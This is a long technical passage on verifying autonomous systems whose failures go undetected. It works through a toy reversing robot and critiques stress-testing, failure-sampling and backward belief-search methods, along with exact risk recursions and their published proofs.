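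The runs must continue after the failure because later readings change the belief. For example, over three steps, the robot's belief in failure after a beep followed by a quiet reading rises from 11.1% to 13.1% if the third reading is quiet and falls to 7.1% if it is a beep.

If the robot's software has no "struck" state, the verifier has to replay the readings twice, once through the software's update and once through the full model with the failure flag. Each candidate is then a pair of final beliefs, one from each replay, and the search has to trace both backward at the same time.

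The main difficulty is getting enough failures. If a system fails once in a million runs, the verifier needs about 20 million ordinary runs to collect 20 failures. Researchers have developed several methods, mostly for other purposes, that find failures faster in simulation.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most probable way in which a system can fail. They use a learning algorithm as an opponent that chooses the disturbances, meaning anything random that affects the system, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. It tries many runs in a simulator and adjusts its choices to increase a reward:

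- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable failure. The miss distance helps the algorithm before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a distant one.

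The algorithm chooses only the seeds, the numbers that determine which random values the simulator draws. It doesn't need to see the simulator's internal state. After each step, the simulator returns the probability of what happened, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the verifier can repeat a failure exactly and record every reading the system received.

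This search method also works for hidden failures, since the system under test does not have to detect the failure. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulator determined this from the aircraft's true positions. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

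The researchers chose starting positions from which a near collision was likely, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters may not have been safe, because the algorithm could have missed a near collision. The 18 runs are useful to a verifier because replaying them gives 18 histories from which to compute candidates.

The robot's most likely failure is to move from clear to near, get a beep, hit the object and then get no beep. This sequence has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0144 and produces the history beep-quiet. A search that returns only this result will miss quiet-quiet, just as the 10% threshold does. The verifier can exclude histories already found and search again, but the most probable single path may still not belong to the history that contributes most to the risk, because many sequences of true states can produce the same readings and the risk in a quiet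 history may be spread over all of them. After three quiet readings, for example, about half of the robot's risk comes from a strike on the second move, and most of the rest from a strike on the third.

Keeping several paths from each search does not guarantee variety either. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Only 28 of the 27,000 paths contained a near collision, and these came from ten encounters.

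Researchers still use this approach. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to apply the same search to maritime systems, again with a simulator that reports whether a failure has occurred.

### Sampling many different failures

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) distinguish three tasks in safety validation: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They point out that a method for estimating the probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, because it produces a distribution of failures from which the most likely can be picked. Choosing a set of candidate beliefs also requires this distribution, because the set has to cover most of the risk.

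One validation method was tested on a neural network that detects runways in images of an aircraft's approach. The network does not report when it misses a runway, but the simulator that generated the image has the correct answer. The method fits a statistical model that predicts failures from the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. It chooses new test points where the prediction is uncertain, along the predicted boundary between success and failure, and inside the predicted failure regions. Its exploration initially favors conditions that are likely in operation, but this preference gradually weakens so that it also tests unlikely ones. The method suits problems with a few inputs, but a long run with a new disturbance at every step has too many to cover this way.

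In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) treat the disturbances as unknown and the failure as observed, and use Bayesian inference to sample disturbances that are probable given that the run failed. They target the distribution in the formula above, except that each sample is a complete run.

Plain random sampling would rarely produce a failure, so the method uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in each disturbance would affect the run. This allows the sampler to move towards failures. Safe runs have zero probability under the target distribution, so they would normally give the sampler no direction. The method therefore gives them a small weight that increases as they come closer to failing. It also starts several sampling chains from different places because a single chain may find one kind of failure and stay there.

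The closest parallel to hidden failures comes from a simulated lunar lander. The lander cannot observe its full state and acts on a belief about that state, updated from noisy measurements of its height, horizontal speed and rate of rotation. A failure is a landing at more than 6 metres per second. With the new method, 16% of the sampled runs ended in failure, compared with 0.003% in plain simulation. In the most likely failure, noise first makes the lander seem slightly closer to the ground than it is and then much further away, so it does not increase thrust when it needs to. Every sample includes the noise added to the measurements, so the verifier can reconstruct the readings and compute the lander's belief at touchdown.

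The 16% measures the sampler's efficiency, and the runs that did not fail have to be removed before computing candidates. The proportions among the failures may also be wrong. If two kinds of failure are so far apart that no chain moves between them, the number of samples of each depends on where the chains started, not on how probable each kind is. The samples can then show which histories lead to failure, but they don't reliably show how much each kind contributes to the risk. Delecki and colleagues' method also requires a simulator whose gradients can be computed, which rules out software supplied only as a finished program, like the ACAS X prototypes.

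Later work trains diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into realistic samples over many small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one to generate failures and tests it on five problems, the largest with 1,200 dimensions. The model's samples matched the true distribution of failures more closely than those from the methods it was compared with.

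*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) drew more than 1,000 failures for each scenario and compared them with failures from plain simulation. Coverage was 0.80, which the paper describes as very high. The model missed a few very rare failures in which a vehicle steered abnormally after the collision. This is a serious gap for hidden failures, because the Cruise car also caused further harm by moving after the impact. The paper also reports that a model that generates more kinds of failure produces more safe runs. A verifier looking for candidates should accept these extra runs, because the simulator can identify and remove them, whereas a missing kind of failure is much harder to notice.

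### Starting from a list of hazards

These methods can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Engineers can identify others through hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could cause harm. Yildiz and colleagues mention two such methods, STPA and CAST, which help engineers list possible causes of an unsafe state but do not show how likely each cause is.

Engineers have to reproduce a listed hazard before it can become a candidate. For example, the analysis of the reversing robot might identify a box that falls below the sensor's field of view when the robot hits it. The engineers reproduce this event in the simulator or in a staged test, record the readings and replay them through the belief update. If the belief in failure stays at zero, they must add the event to the model before searching. If the belief rises only slightly, as it does after quiet-quiet, the event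 still belongs in the set of candidates as long as such histories are common enough. Engineers have to use the transition model to estimate how common these histories are, so they should keep the reproduced runs separate from the sampled failures when they estimate shares of the risk.

Hazard analysis is especially useful for harm that the system causes without touching anything, as in the crash behind the stationary Waymo. Someone first has to decide that a collision between two other vehicles counts as a failure and include those vehicles in the state. The simulator can then flag these collisions as failures, and the sampling methods can look for similar events.

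### When the set is large enough

If the verifier can list every history, they can add candidates, starting with those that contribute most to the risk, until the remaining risk is acceptably small. For the robot, covering 90% of the risk takes two candidates, and covering 98% takes three.

For larger systems, the verifier can test the set on a new sample of failure runs that were not used to choose it. They replay the readings from each run and count how many runs end in a belief outside the set. If 59 independent failures all end inside it, they can be 95% confident that the set covers at least 95% of the risk, since a set that covered less would pass with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. To show 99% coverage with the same confidence, they need 299 failures that all end inside the set. If the set fails, they should add the missing beliefs and repeat the test with a new sample.

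A set with only beep-quiet would almost certainly fail this test, since 28% of new strikes would end outside it. Adding quiet-quiet raises the coverage to 90%, but the chance of passing is still only about 0.2%. A verifier who chose candidates by threshold would therefore learn from the test that quiet histories were missing, which the threshold alone would not reveal.

The test is valid only if the new failures are as varied as those the system would have in use. Plain simulation produces such failures if the models are right, but for a system that fails once in a million runs, 59 failures require about 59 million runs. A faster sampler needs fewer runs, but its samples must have the right proportions, or the verifier has to correct for the difference. If the same sampler generates both the candidates and the test failures, any kind of failure it cannot generate will be missing from both.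 The test failures should therefore come from a different method, and at least some should come from plain simulation.

With continuous sensor readings, no two runs end in exactly the same belief, so the verifier has to decide when two beliefs are close enough to count as one candidate. The straight-line distance between the probabilities can be misleading. By this measure, the closest pair among the robot's four final beliefs is quiet-quiet and beep-quiet, because both give most of their probability to clear. But the belief in failure is about 20 times higher in one than in the other (11% versus 0.5%), so merging them would combine the most suspicious history with the most common one. The verifier should group beliefs only if their beliefs in failure are also similar in relative terms.

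## Searching backward from a suspected failure

The backward search of Yildiz and colleagues starts from a candidate final belief, such as the robot's belief after a beep and then silence. It reconstructs possible pasts one step at a time and computes how probable each one is.

A verifier who found the suspected failure by replaying a simulated failure already knows one sequence of events that leads to it. Searching backward can find others, including some that start in situations no simulated run has reached.

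### Why forward search seldom reaches a failure

Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many possible futures from the current belief. It stores their histories in a branching tree and records the average outcome of each branch. Later simulations favour branches with good averages, so the tree grows mostly where the results are promising. Silver and Veness extended the method to POMDPs in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). Their algorithm, POMCP, could plan in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

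Tree search guides a simulation by choosing actions, which is of little use in verification because the policy under test already determines the action at every belief. Only the state transitions and sensor readings can still vary, and the simulator samples these at their ordinary probabilities. A failure that requires ten events in a row, each with probability 0.3, occurs in about one run in 170,000. One that requires fifteen such events occurs in about one run in 70 million.

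Engineers can make failures more frequent by changing the probabilities in the simulator, as the samplers in the previous section do. Importance sampling then weights each run to correct for the change, but Yildiz and colleagues note that wrong weights bias the estimate.

The search works out which beliefs could have come one step earlier and samples from them, because even a robot with three states can have infinitely many beliefs. If the system could observe the true state, the search could instead list the states from which the policy leads to the failure.

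### How the tree grows

Each node of the tree holds a belief and the history that leads from it to the final belief. From a node with belief bₜ, the search takes the following steps:

1. Draw a reading o that the system might have received just before it held bₜ.
2. Choose an action a that might have preceded this reading.
3. Solve a linear program to find the predecessor beliefs that a and o would turn into bₜ.
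4. Sample one of these predecessors and add it to the tree, with a and o at the front of its history.
5. Repeat from the new belief until the history reaches the chosen depth, then compute the probability of the whole history and use it to update the averages along the branch.

The search draws the reading with probability P(o) = Σ Z(o | s′) bₜ(s′), summed over all states s′. After beep-quiet, the robot's belief is 0.838 clear, 0.051 near and 0.111 struck, so the search draws quiet 86% of the time and a beep 14%. But bₜ already takes the last reading into account, so this formula counts that reading twice. In this case a beep could not have led to bₜ, so 14% of the draws are wasted. The final probabilities are unaffected, because the search computes them separately.

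To choose the action, the search gives each one a score and takes the highest:

score(a) = Q(aoh) + k · √(ln N(oh) / N(aoh))

Here h is the history from the present node to the final belief, oh is h with the reading o in front, and aoh is oh with the action a in front. N counts how often the search has visited a history. Q is the average probability of the full-length histories that the search has found with this ending. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, scaled by the constant k. This is an upper-confidence rule because it scores each action by an optimistic estimate of its value. Silver and Veness use the same rule, with expected reward in place of probability.

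Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times. It has tried "go" 90 times with an average of 0.13 and "wait" 10 times with an average of 0.05. If k is 0.1, the scores are 0.15 and 0.12, so it tries "go" again. If k is 0.5, they are 0.24 and 0.39, so it tries "wait". Path probabilities shrink as the tree gets deeper, so k has to shrink with them. If the averages are typically around one in a million, they have almost no effect on the scores when k is near 1, and the search tries all actions about equally often.

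When the search reaches a new history, it is supposed to choose actions at random until it reaches the full depth. The published pseudocode adds each history to the tree before checking whether it is new, so this random phase would never begin. Anyone who implements the method has to do the check before adding the history.

The search runs a set number of simulations at each depth, starting each simulation from a belief stored at the previous depth. The verifier can run many simulations in parallel, and can stop the search at any time and keep the results so far.

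### The linear program

The search must check that the policy would have chosen action a at the predecessor. It can do this if the policy consists of alpha-vectors. An alpha-vector lists, for each state, the expected total reward from starting in that state and following a particular plan. To score a plan for a belief b, the system multiplies each number in the plan's alpha-vector by the probability of its state and adds the results. This score is written α · b. The system then takes the first action of the plan with the highest score.

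The robot's rule can be written in this form by giving "go" the vector (1, −1, 1) and "wait" the vector (0, 0, 0), with entries for clear, near and struck in that order. The score of "go" is then 1 − 2b(near), which is below the score of "wait", 0, exactly when the belief in near exceeds 0.5. These vectors lead to the same actions as the rule, although their entries are not real expected rewards.

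A linear program finds the values that minimise a sum, subject to conditions that only add up multiples of the unknowns. Bayes' rule does not fit this form directly, because it divides by the probability of the reading. Yildiz and colleagues therefore solve for an unnormalised version of the predecessor, x, and divide by its total afterwards. For an action a and a reading o, define

(Mx)(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) x(s)

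This is the Bayes update without the division. The program minimises the total of the mismatches u(s′) under these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| −u(s′) ≤ bₜ(s′) − (Mx)(s′) ≤ u(s′) for every s′ | u(s′) measures how far the updated belief is from the target in state s′ |
| αₐ · x ≥ αₖ · x for every other vector αₖ | The policy would choose action a |
| x(s) ≥ 0 for every s | No probability is negative |
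| Σ (Mx)(s′) = 1 | The updated belief is a valid probability distribution |
| Σ (Mx)(s′) ≥ z · Σ x(s) | Reading o has probability at least z |
| x(s) = 0 if state s cannot produce reading o after action a | The solution leaves out states that the reading rules out |

The predecessor belief is x divided by the sum of its entries. Because the entries of Mx add up to 1, the probability of the reading at this predecessor is one divided by the sum of the entries of x. The condition with z therefore requires that sum to be at most 1/z.

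If several alpha-vectors begin with the same action, each applies to a different set of beliefs, so the search needs a separate program for each vector.

### One step back for the robot

To take one step back from the belief after beep-quiet, try the action "go" and the reading quiet. An exact predecessor has to satisfy three equations, one for each state:

0.81 x(clear) + 0.45 x(near) = 0.838

0.02 x(clear) + 0.06 x(near) = 0.051

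0.18 x(near) + 0.90 x(struck) = 0.111

The factor 0.81, for example, is the chance that a robot in clear stays there (0.9) multiplied by the chance that its sensor is then quiet (0.9). The only solution to the equations is 0.693 for clear, 0.616 for near and 0 for struck. Dividing these by their total, 1.309, gives the robot's belief after the first beep, which is 0.53 clear and 0.47 near. The probability of a quiet reading at that belief is 1/1.309, or 0.76. At that belief, the robot would go, because its belief in near is below 0.5.

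A second step back, with "go" and a beep, recovers the rest of the run. It leads to certainty that the robot is in clear, where a beep has probability 0.17.

No other pair of action and reading can lead exactly to the belief after beep-quiet. In that belief, near is only about one-sixteenth as likely as clear, whereas after the robot moves and hears a beep, near is always at least eight-ninths as likely as clear. If the robot had waited and heard nothing, its earlier belief in near would have been 0.19, and at that belief the policy has it move instead of wait.

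The program still returns the closest match in these cases. For waiting and a quiet reading, it finds a belief in which the probability of near is exactly 0.5. After the update, that probability is 0.18 instead of 0.05, and the total mismatch is 0.26. For moving and a beep, the total mismatch is at least 0.74. The published algorithm discards a branch only if the program has no solution, so it would keep both. Yildiz and colleagues expect the mismatch to be close to zero, but acknowledge in a footnote that some sampled beliefs may have no exact predecessor. The verifier should set a limit on the mismatch and discard branches that exceed it.

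### When many beliefs could have come before

The robot's equations have a single solution because different earlier beliefs always lead to different updated beliefs. In many cases, though, several earlier beliefs lead to the same updated one. Two states may lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so the updated belief doesn't depend on which of the two was more likely. Or a reading may occur in only one state, so the updated belief gives that state a probability of 1 whatever the earlier belief was.

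Suppose the robot has the contact switch from the previous section, which fires in a quarter of strikes and never otherwise. When the switch fires, the robot becomes certain of a strike, whatever it believed before. Every earlier belief with some probability on near or struck is therefore an exact predecessor, provided the robot would have moved. The same happens on the first step back from any failure that the system recognises with certainty, as in the experiments of Yildiz and colleagues.

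The program's last condition excludes many of these beliefs. A robot in clear cannot hit anything on the next move, so it cannot make the switch fire. The condition therefore sets the probability of clear to zero, even though after one beep the robot assigns clear a probability of 0.53 and may well hit something. Since the robot only moves if its belief in near is at most 0.5, every remaining predecessor assigns at least 0.5 to struck. The verifier can drop the condition. Yildiz and colleagues include it to prevent meaningless solutions in which the updated belief is zero everywhere, but these are already ruled out because the updated probabilities must add up to 1.

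Without this condition, and with z set to 0.02, the predecessors form a region with five corners. The region includes the belief after one beep, at which the switch fires with probability 0.024. A standard solver returns only one corner, so Yildiz and colleagues find the others by pivoting. They first turn each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable. Each corner has a set of variables that can be nonzero. Swapping one variable in this set for one outside it leads to a neighbouring corner, and the search repeats these swaps until it finds no new corners. Any weighted average of the corners is also a solution.

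The search then draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. On average, each corner's weight is proportional to the probability of getting the reading at that corner. If a region has two corners, where the reading has probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, their average weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

This works against the verifier in the switch example. The switch is most likely to fire if the robot has already hit something, so most of the weight goes to corners with a high probability of struck. The average sampled predecessor gives struck 70%, near 21% and clear 9%. Searching further back from these beliefs mostly finds earlier ones in which the strike had already happened. The problem does not arise in the gridworld experiment because a run ends when it reaches the final cell, whereas a failure flag stays set while the system keeps running.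 To find the moments before the strike, the verifier can add a linear constraint that limits the predecessor's probability of failure, for example to 10%.

A large region also contains beliefs that the system may never hold. The linear program checks only that the policy would choose the right action and that the update leads to the target. It does not check whether the system can reach the predecessor from its real starting belief.

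### Choosing z

A low z lets the search reach beliefs from which the reading was very unlikely. Raising z concentrates the search on probable steps, but if z is too high, no solution exists. Yildiz and colleagues first solve a smaller linear program to find the highest possible value, z_max. They then draw z from between 0 and z_max with probability proportional to exp(cz), so a larger constant c makes higher values more likely.

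The program for z_max requires a valid belief at which the policy chooses a, but it does not require that belief to lead to bₜ. As a result, the search can exclude the correct predecessor. For the robot's action "go" and a quiet reading, z_max is 0.9, which occurs when the robot has already hit something. At the only exact predecessor, the reading has probability 0.76, so the search excludes that predecessor whenever it draws a z between 0.76 and 0.9. If c is 5, this happens about half the time.

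A small mismatch after the update doesn't guarantee that the earlier belief is close to the right one. With z at 0.8, the total mismatch is only 0.03, but the search returns predecessors that give about 70% to clear, 25% to near and 5% or 6% to struck. The true predecessor gives 53% to clear, 47% to near and nothing to struck. The verifier can avoid this error by maximising the probability of the reading only over beliefs that lead exactly to bₜ, and skipping the branch if there are none.

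### The probability of a path

When a branch reaches the chosen depth, the search computes its path probability, which Yildiz and colleagues call the terminal Bayesian probability. Take a history with two steps. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities, the chance of receiving o₁ and then o₂ is the chance of o₁ multiplied by the chance of o₂ given o₁. The belief b₁ after the first step contains everything in the past that matters for the second, so the two factors are P(o₁ | b₀, a₁) and P(o₂ | b₁, a₂). For n steps,

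P(h | b₀, π) = P(o₁ | b₀, a₁) · P(o₂ | b₁, a₂) · … · P(oₙ | bₙ₋₁, aₙ)

Actions add no factors to the path probability, because the policy is deterministic. Belief updates add none, because a belief, an action and a reading together determine the next belief. For beep-quiet, the path probability is 0.17 × 0.76 = 0.13, as in the table of the robot's four histories.

The search computes this product forward from the earliest belief in the branch, using the recorded actions and readings but recomputing every belief with Bayes' rule. If each backward step was exact, the recomputed beliefs match those in the tree. If some steps had a mismatch, the recomputed beliefs drift from the stored ones and the run ends at a slightly different belief.

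The published algorithm doesn't check that the policy would still choose the recorded actions at the recomputed beliefs. Suppose the tree holds a belief of 0.49 in near, at which the robot goes, but the recomputed belief is 0.51, at which it waits. The recorded history then has probability zero, but the product would still be positive. The verifier needs to apply the policy to each recomputed belief and discard the history if any action differs. If the robot's software has no struck state, this check uses the software's own belief.

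### Why one history gives a lower bound

From the same starting belief, different sequences of readings can lead to the same final belief. No two of these sequences can occur in the same run, so the probability of reaching the final belief is the sum of the path probabilities of all the sequences that lead to it. Each path probability is therefore a lower bound. Yildiz and colleagues present this bound as their main theorem, but their proof sums probabilities over a set of earlier beliefs, and the argument requires a sum over the histories that start from one belief.

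The true probability can equal the bound, although the paper calls the bound strict, meaning that the true probability is always higher. The robot, starting in clear, can reach its beep-quiet belief in two steps only through that history, so the path probability of 0.13 is the exact probability of reaching that belief.

A more serious gap opens when a branch does not end exactly at the chosen final belief. Its path probability is then a bound on reaching the belief where it really ended, which may carry a different risk. Yildiz and colleagues treat the difference as negligible. For hidden failures, the verifier doesn't have to rely on this, because the forward calculation also gives the actual final belief, b_h. As in the robot's table, the contributions of all histories of H steps add up to the failure probability, so each contribution is a valid lower bound:

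P(f_H = 1 | b, π) ≥ P(h | b, π) · b_h(failure)

The bound holds whether or not the search landed on the chosen candidate, provided the verifier uses the recomputed belief and checks the actions. If the system recognises the failure with certainty, the belief in failure is 1 and the bound equals the path probability.

Suppose a robot has just heard one beep and is about to move. The chance that its next move hits something is 0.47 × 0.2 = 9.4%. The next reading is quiet with probability 0.76, and the probability of failure given that history is 11.1%, so this history alone gives a lower bound of 8.5% on the chance of a hit. The remaining 0.9 percentage points come from cases where the robot hits something and then hears a second beep.

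With many readings and steps, each history may account for only a tiny part of the risk. A bound of one in a million from a single history is then compatible with almost any true failure probability, so it cannot show that a system is safe.

### The gridworld accuracy test

Yildiz and colleagues tested the path probabilities on their 8-by-8 grid. The agent can try to move left, right, up or down. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Its position readings are correct 90% of the time, and an incorrect reading shows a neighbouring cell.

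The tree started from the cell with the highest reward and extended backward by up to ten steps, which produced 896 beliefs. For each belief, the researchers ran 100,000 forward simulations under the agent's policy, with whatever readings occurred, and counted how often the agent reached the cell. The path probabilities were lower than these frequencies, as the theorem predicts.

In a second comparison, Yildiz and colleagues fixed the actions and readings to those recorded in the tree and again ran 100,000 simulations. The median error was below 1.5 percentage points at every depth and shrank as depth increased. They think it shrank because the agent is less likely to reach a particular cell from further away. An error of 0.4 percentage points is small if the true probability is 20%, but not if the true probability is 0.5%.

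Chance alone would cause errors much smaller than 1.5 points. If the true probability is 10%, 100,000 runs give an estimate within about 0.2 points of it in 95% of cases. Errors well above this must come from elsewhere, most likely from inexact backward steps. Yildiz and colleagues list three possible causes: the way they sample beliefs, linear programs with more than one solution, and rounding errors in the solver.

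A more basic limitation is that the test's target was the agent's goal, which its policy tries to reach and which the agent knows when it has reached. The paper reports no such comparison for the tree that starts from an unsafe cell, or for the collisions in the intersection study. The result therefore supports the method's arithmetic for a fairly common and visible event, but doesn't show how accurate the method is for rare or hidden failures.

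### Whether the search converges

Yildiz and colleagues also state that the search converges to the true probabilities as the number of simulations grows. By their theorem, the averages Q approach their optimal values, and the bias shrinks in proportion to log N / N, where N is the number of visits. They take this result from Silver and Veness, who proved it for POMCP by treating each history as a state in a fully observable decision problem. That proof relies on a 2006 result for UCT, the standard form of tree search with an upper-confidence rule.

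*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) identifies a gap in the 2006 proof. The proof requires the probability of a large error to fall exponentially as the search continues. But the results at each node depend on choices further along the tree, which keep changing as the search adapts to earlier results. A lemma in the proof assumes a kind of independence that the results at each node do not have, so Shah and colleagues call the proof of the main theorem "incorrect as stated".

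They repair it by changing the bonus to one proportional, in the notation above, to N(oh)^¼ / N(aoh)^½, which grows faster with the total number of visits than the logarithmic bonus. The part of the error that more simulations can remove then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, which is slower than originally claimed. Shah and colleagues study problems with visible states. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later research extended such an analysis from deterministic to random transitions.

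Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, extend the repair to POMDPs. They note that POMCP's guarantee holds only as the number of simulations grows without limit, so it doesn't cover a search that stops after a finite number. With the new bonus, they bound the probability of a given error after any number of simulations. Their proof for discrete readings assumes that there are finitely many possible readings and that each has at least some fixed minimum probability. The constants in the bound depend on the depth of the tree and the number of actions, among other things.

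All these results concern forward search, and it is unclear whether they apply to backward search. In a forward search, the simulator draws each reading with its real probability, so the average over many simulations approaches a real expected value. The backward search draws readings from a formula that counts evidence twice, z from a distribution chosen for convenience, and beliefs with weights that favour certain corners, and its average depends on all three choices. With the corrected bonus, that average might converge to the best one this sampling scheme can produce, which is not the probability of failure. Convergence would also not mean that the search had found every predecessor.

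The lower bound holds even if the search has not converged, because a history's path probability is correct under the model once the verifier has found the history and recomputed it forward. Running more simulations improves the chance of finding other histories.

### Size and depth

The linear program has an unknown for every state, so the number of states must be finite. Engineers have to divide continuous positions and speeds into boxes, as Yildiz and colleagues did at the intersection, and group continuous readings, because the search handles one particular reading at a time. For forward search, Kong and Indelman assign each reading to the nearest of a finite number of representative readings and include the resulting error in their bound. A similar analysis for backward search would have to show how the grouping changes the set of predecessors.

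The policy condition is linear only because the policy consists of alpha-vectors. A neural network that maps beliefs or camera images directly to actions does not generally divide the beliefs into regions with a few flat boundaries. The verifier could approximate the network with alpha-vectors, but the path probabilities would then describe the approximation rather than the network. To get valid bounds, the verifier would have to run the real policy along every recorded history and keep only the histories in which it takes the recorded actions.

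Finding one corner of a region is fast, but listing all of them can be impossible. A single linear condition on beliefs over 1,296 states can leave a region with more than 400,000 corners, and each further condition can multiply that number. Having many corners also makes the samples less varied, because the Dirichlet weights spread over all the corners and most samples end up near the middle of the region. The verifier could use a random selection of corners instead, which would keep the path probabilities valid but cover less of the region.

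The number of possible histories grows with depth. In the gridworld, four actions and 64 readings give up to 256 combinations per step, or about 10²⁴ over ten steps. Most of these cannot happen, but a tree of 896 beliefs still covers only a small part of the rest. Yildiz and colleagues recommend choosing a depth by trying several to see how the estimates change, and by considering how quickly situations develop in the system under test. For the intersection, they searched back 20 steps, or two seconds, and obtained 5,261 beliefs. They also suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities further back, much as the chess program AlphaZero uses one to judge positions without playing them out.

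Searching back two seconds may be enough for a collision that the car notices at once. For a hidden failure, the search has to go back past the failure itself, which may have happened long before the suspicious belief arose. After 33 quiet readings, the robot's belief in failure is just over 50%. Searching back 20 steps from there reaches the belief after 13 quiet readings, which already gives a strike a probability of about 10%. To find how those earlier strikes happened, the search has to continue to the start of the run.

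## Backward calculations that give exact values or guaranteed bounds

A sampled tree gives only lower bounds on the failure probability, so it can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. Showing safety requires an upper bound, and the calculation of that bound must include every path.

### The exact recursion

Such a calculation is short if the system follows a fixed sequence of actions. Let vₜ(s) be the probability that the failure flag stands at 1 at the horizon H, given that the system is in state s at step t. At the horizon, this value is 1 for every failure state and 0 for every other state. One step earlier, it is the average of the values of the states that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

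vₜ(s) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, aₜ₊₁) · vₜ₊₁(s′)

For a robot that always goes, the values are:

| Moves left | clear | near | struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.288 | 1 |

For example, with two moves left, a robot in the near state hits the object on the next move with probability 0.2. With probability 0.3 it stays in the near state, then has a 0.2 chance of a hit on the last move, which adds 0.06. If it moves to the clear state instead, it cannot hit anything on the last move.

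The risk from a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief. A robot that is certainly in clear has a 2% chance of hitting something in two moves, as before. If it is equally likely to be in clear or near, the chance is 14%. The verifier computes the values once and can then find the risk from any starting belief with a single weighted sum.

The recursion runs on true states, so it works even if the system doesn't detect the failure. It doesn't use the observation model, because the readings cannot change actions that are already fixed, and it requires no sampling. With the 1,296 states of the intersection study, each step back takes at most 1.7 million multiplications, so an ordinary computer could go back 20 steps in about a second.

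The result is exact only for the model. To allow for limited data, the verifier can use the worst value in each probability's confidence interval. In the 1,000 two-step test runs described earlier, engineers would expect about 1,900 moves from clear, including 190 to near. They would also expect about 100 moves from near, including 20 that end in a strike. The upper ends of the 95% intervals are about 11.4% for moving from clear to near and 29% for moving from near to a strike. Their product, 3.3%, is an upper bound on the two-step risk with about 95% confidence, provided that the states are well chosen.

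### Policies with finite memory

Most systems react to what they sense. The recursion still works if the policy bases its actions on a finite memory, which can be in one of a limited number of memory states m. The policy chooses action π(m), and a rule μ(m, o) gives the next memory state after reading o. The verifier treats each pair of a true state and a memory state as one state:

vₜ(s, m) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, π(m)) · Σₒ Z(o | s′) · vₜ₊₁(s′, μ(m, o))

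Suppose the robot's memory counts the consecutive beeps it has just heard, up to two. The robot waits if the count is two and goes otherwise. Three true states and three memory states make nine pairs. With one move left, a robot in near has a 20% chance of a strike if the count is zero or one, and no chance if it is two. With two moves left, the risk from near is 26% if the count is zero but 21.2% if it is one, because a second beep would make the robot wait. With three moves left, the risk for a robot that starts in clear is 3.9%, compared with 4.4% for one that always goes.

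This counter makes the same choices as the robot's belief-based rule for the first four steps, so the 3.9% is exact for both. They first differ after three beeps followed by silence. The silence resets the counter, so the robot goes, whereas the belief-based rule would make it wait because its belief in "near" is still 0.77. The recursion describes the robot exactly if engineers build the counter into it, but if they only use the counter to approximate the belief-based rule, the result beyond four steps is an estimate.

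### Chaining scenarios together

Many controllers that rely on neural networks have no memory. The network estimates the current state from a single image, and the controller acts on that estimate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* applies the recursion to such systems when conditions, such as lighting, change during a run.

A scenario is one condition that lasts a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, the researchers compute a vector b and a matrix A. The entry b(s) is the probability of failing during the scenario after starting in s, so it is the value that the recursion produces. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability of ending in s′ without having failed. If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the combined failure vector is

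b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The first term covers failures in scenario 1, and the second covers runs that survive scenario 1 and fail in scenario 2. For the robot, the probability of failing within two moves is 0.02 from clear and 0.26 from near, so b = (0.02, 0.26). After two moves from clear, the robot is in clear with probability 0.86 and in near with probability 0.12. Its risk over four moves is therefore 0.02 + 0.86 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.26 = 6.8%. Running the recursion back four steps gives the same value.

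The verifier often knows only roughly where a run will start. Because the risk is a weighted sum, a linear program can find the worst starting distribution that meets given conditions. If the robot starts in clear with probability at least 90%, and otherwise in near, the worst-case risk over two moves is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 4.4%. The verifier can also choose an acceptable risk and calculate which starting distributions satisfy it. To keep the two-move risk at or below 5%, the initial probability of near must be at most 12.5%.

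The main experiment uses TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The model has 15 safe states, and the aircraft fails if it drifts more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table gives the highest failure probability over two scenarios of 20 steps each, if the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting near the centreline and roughly straight.

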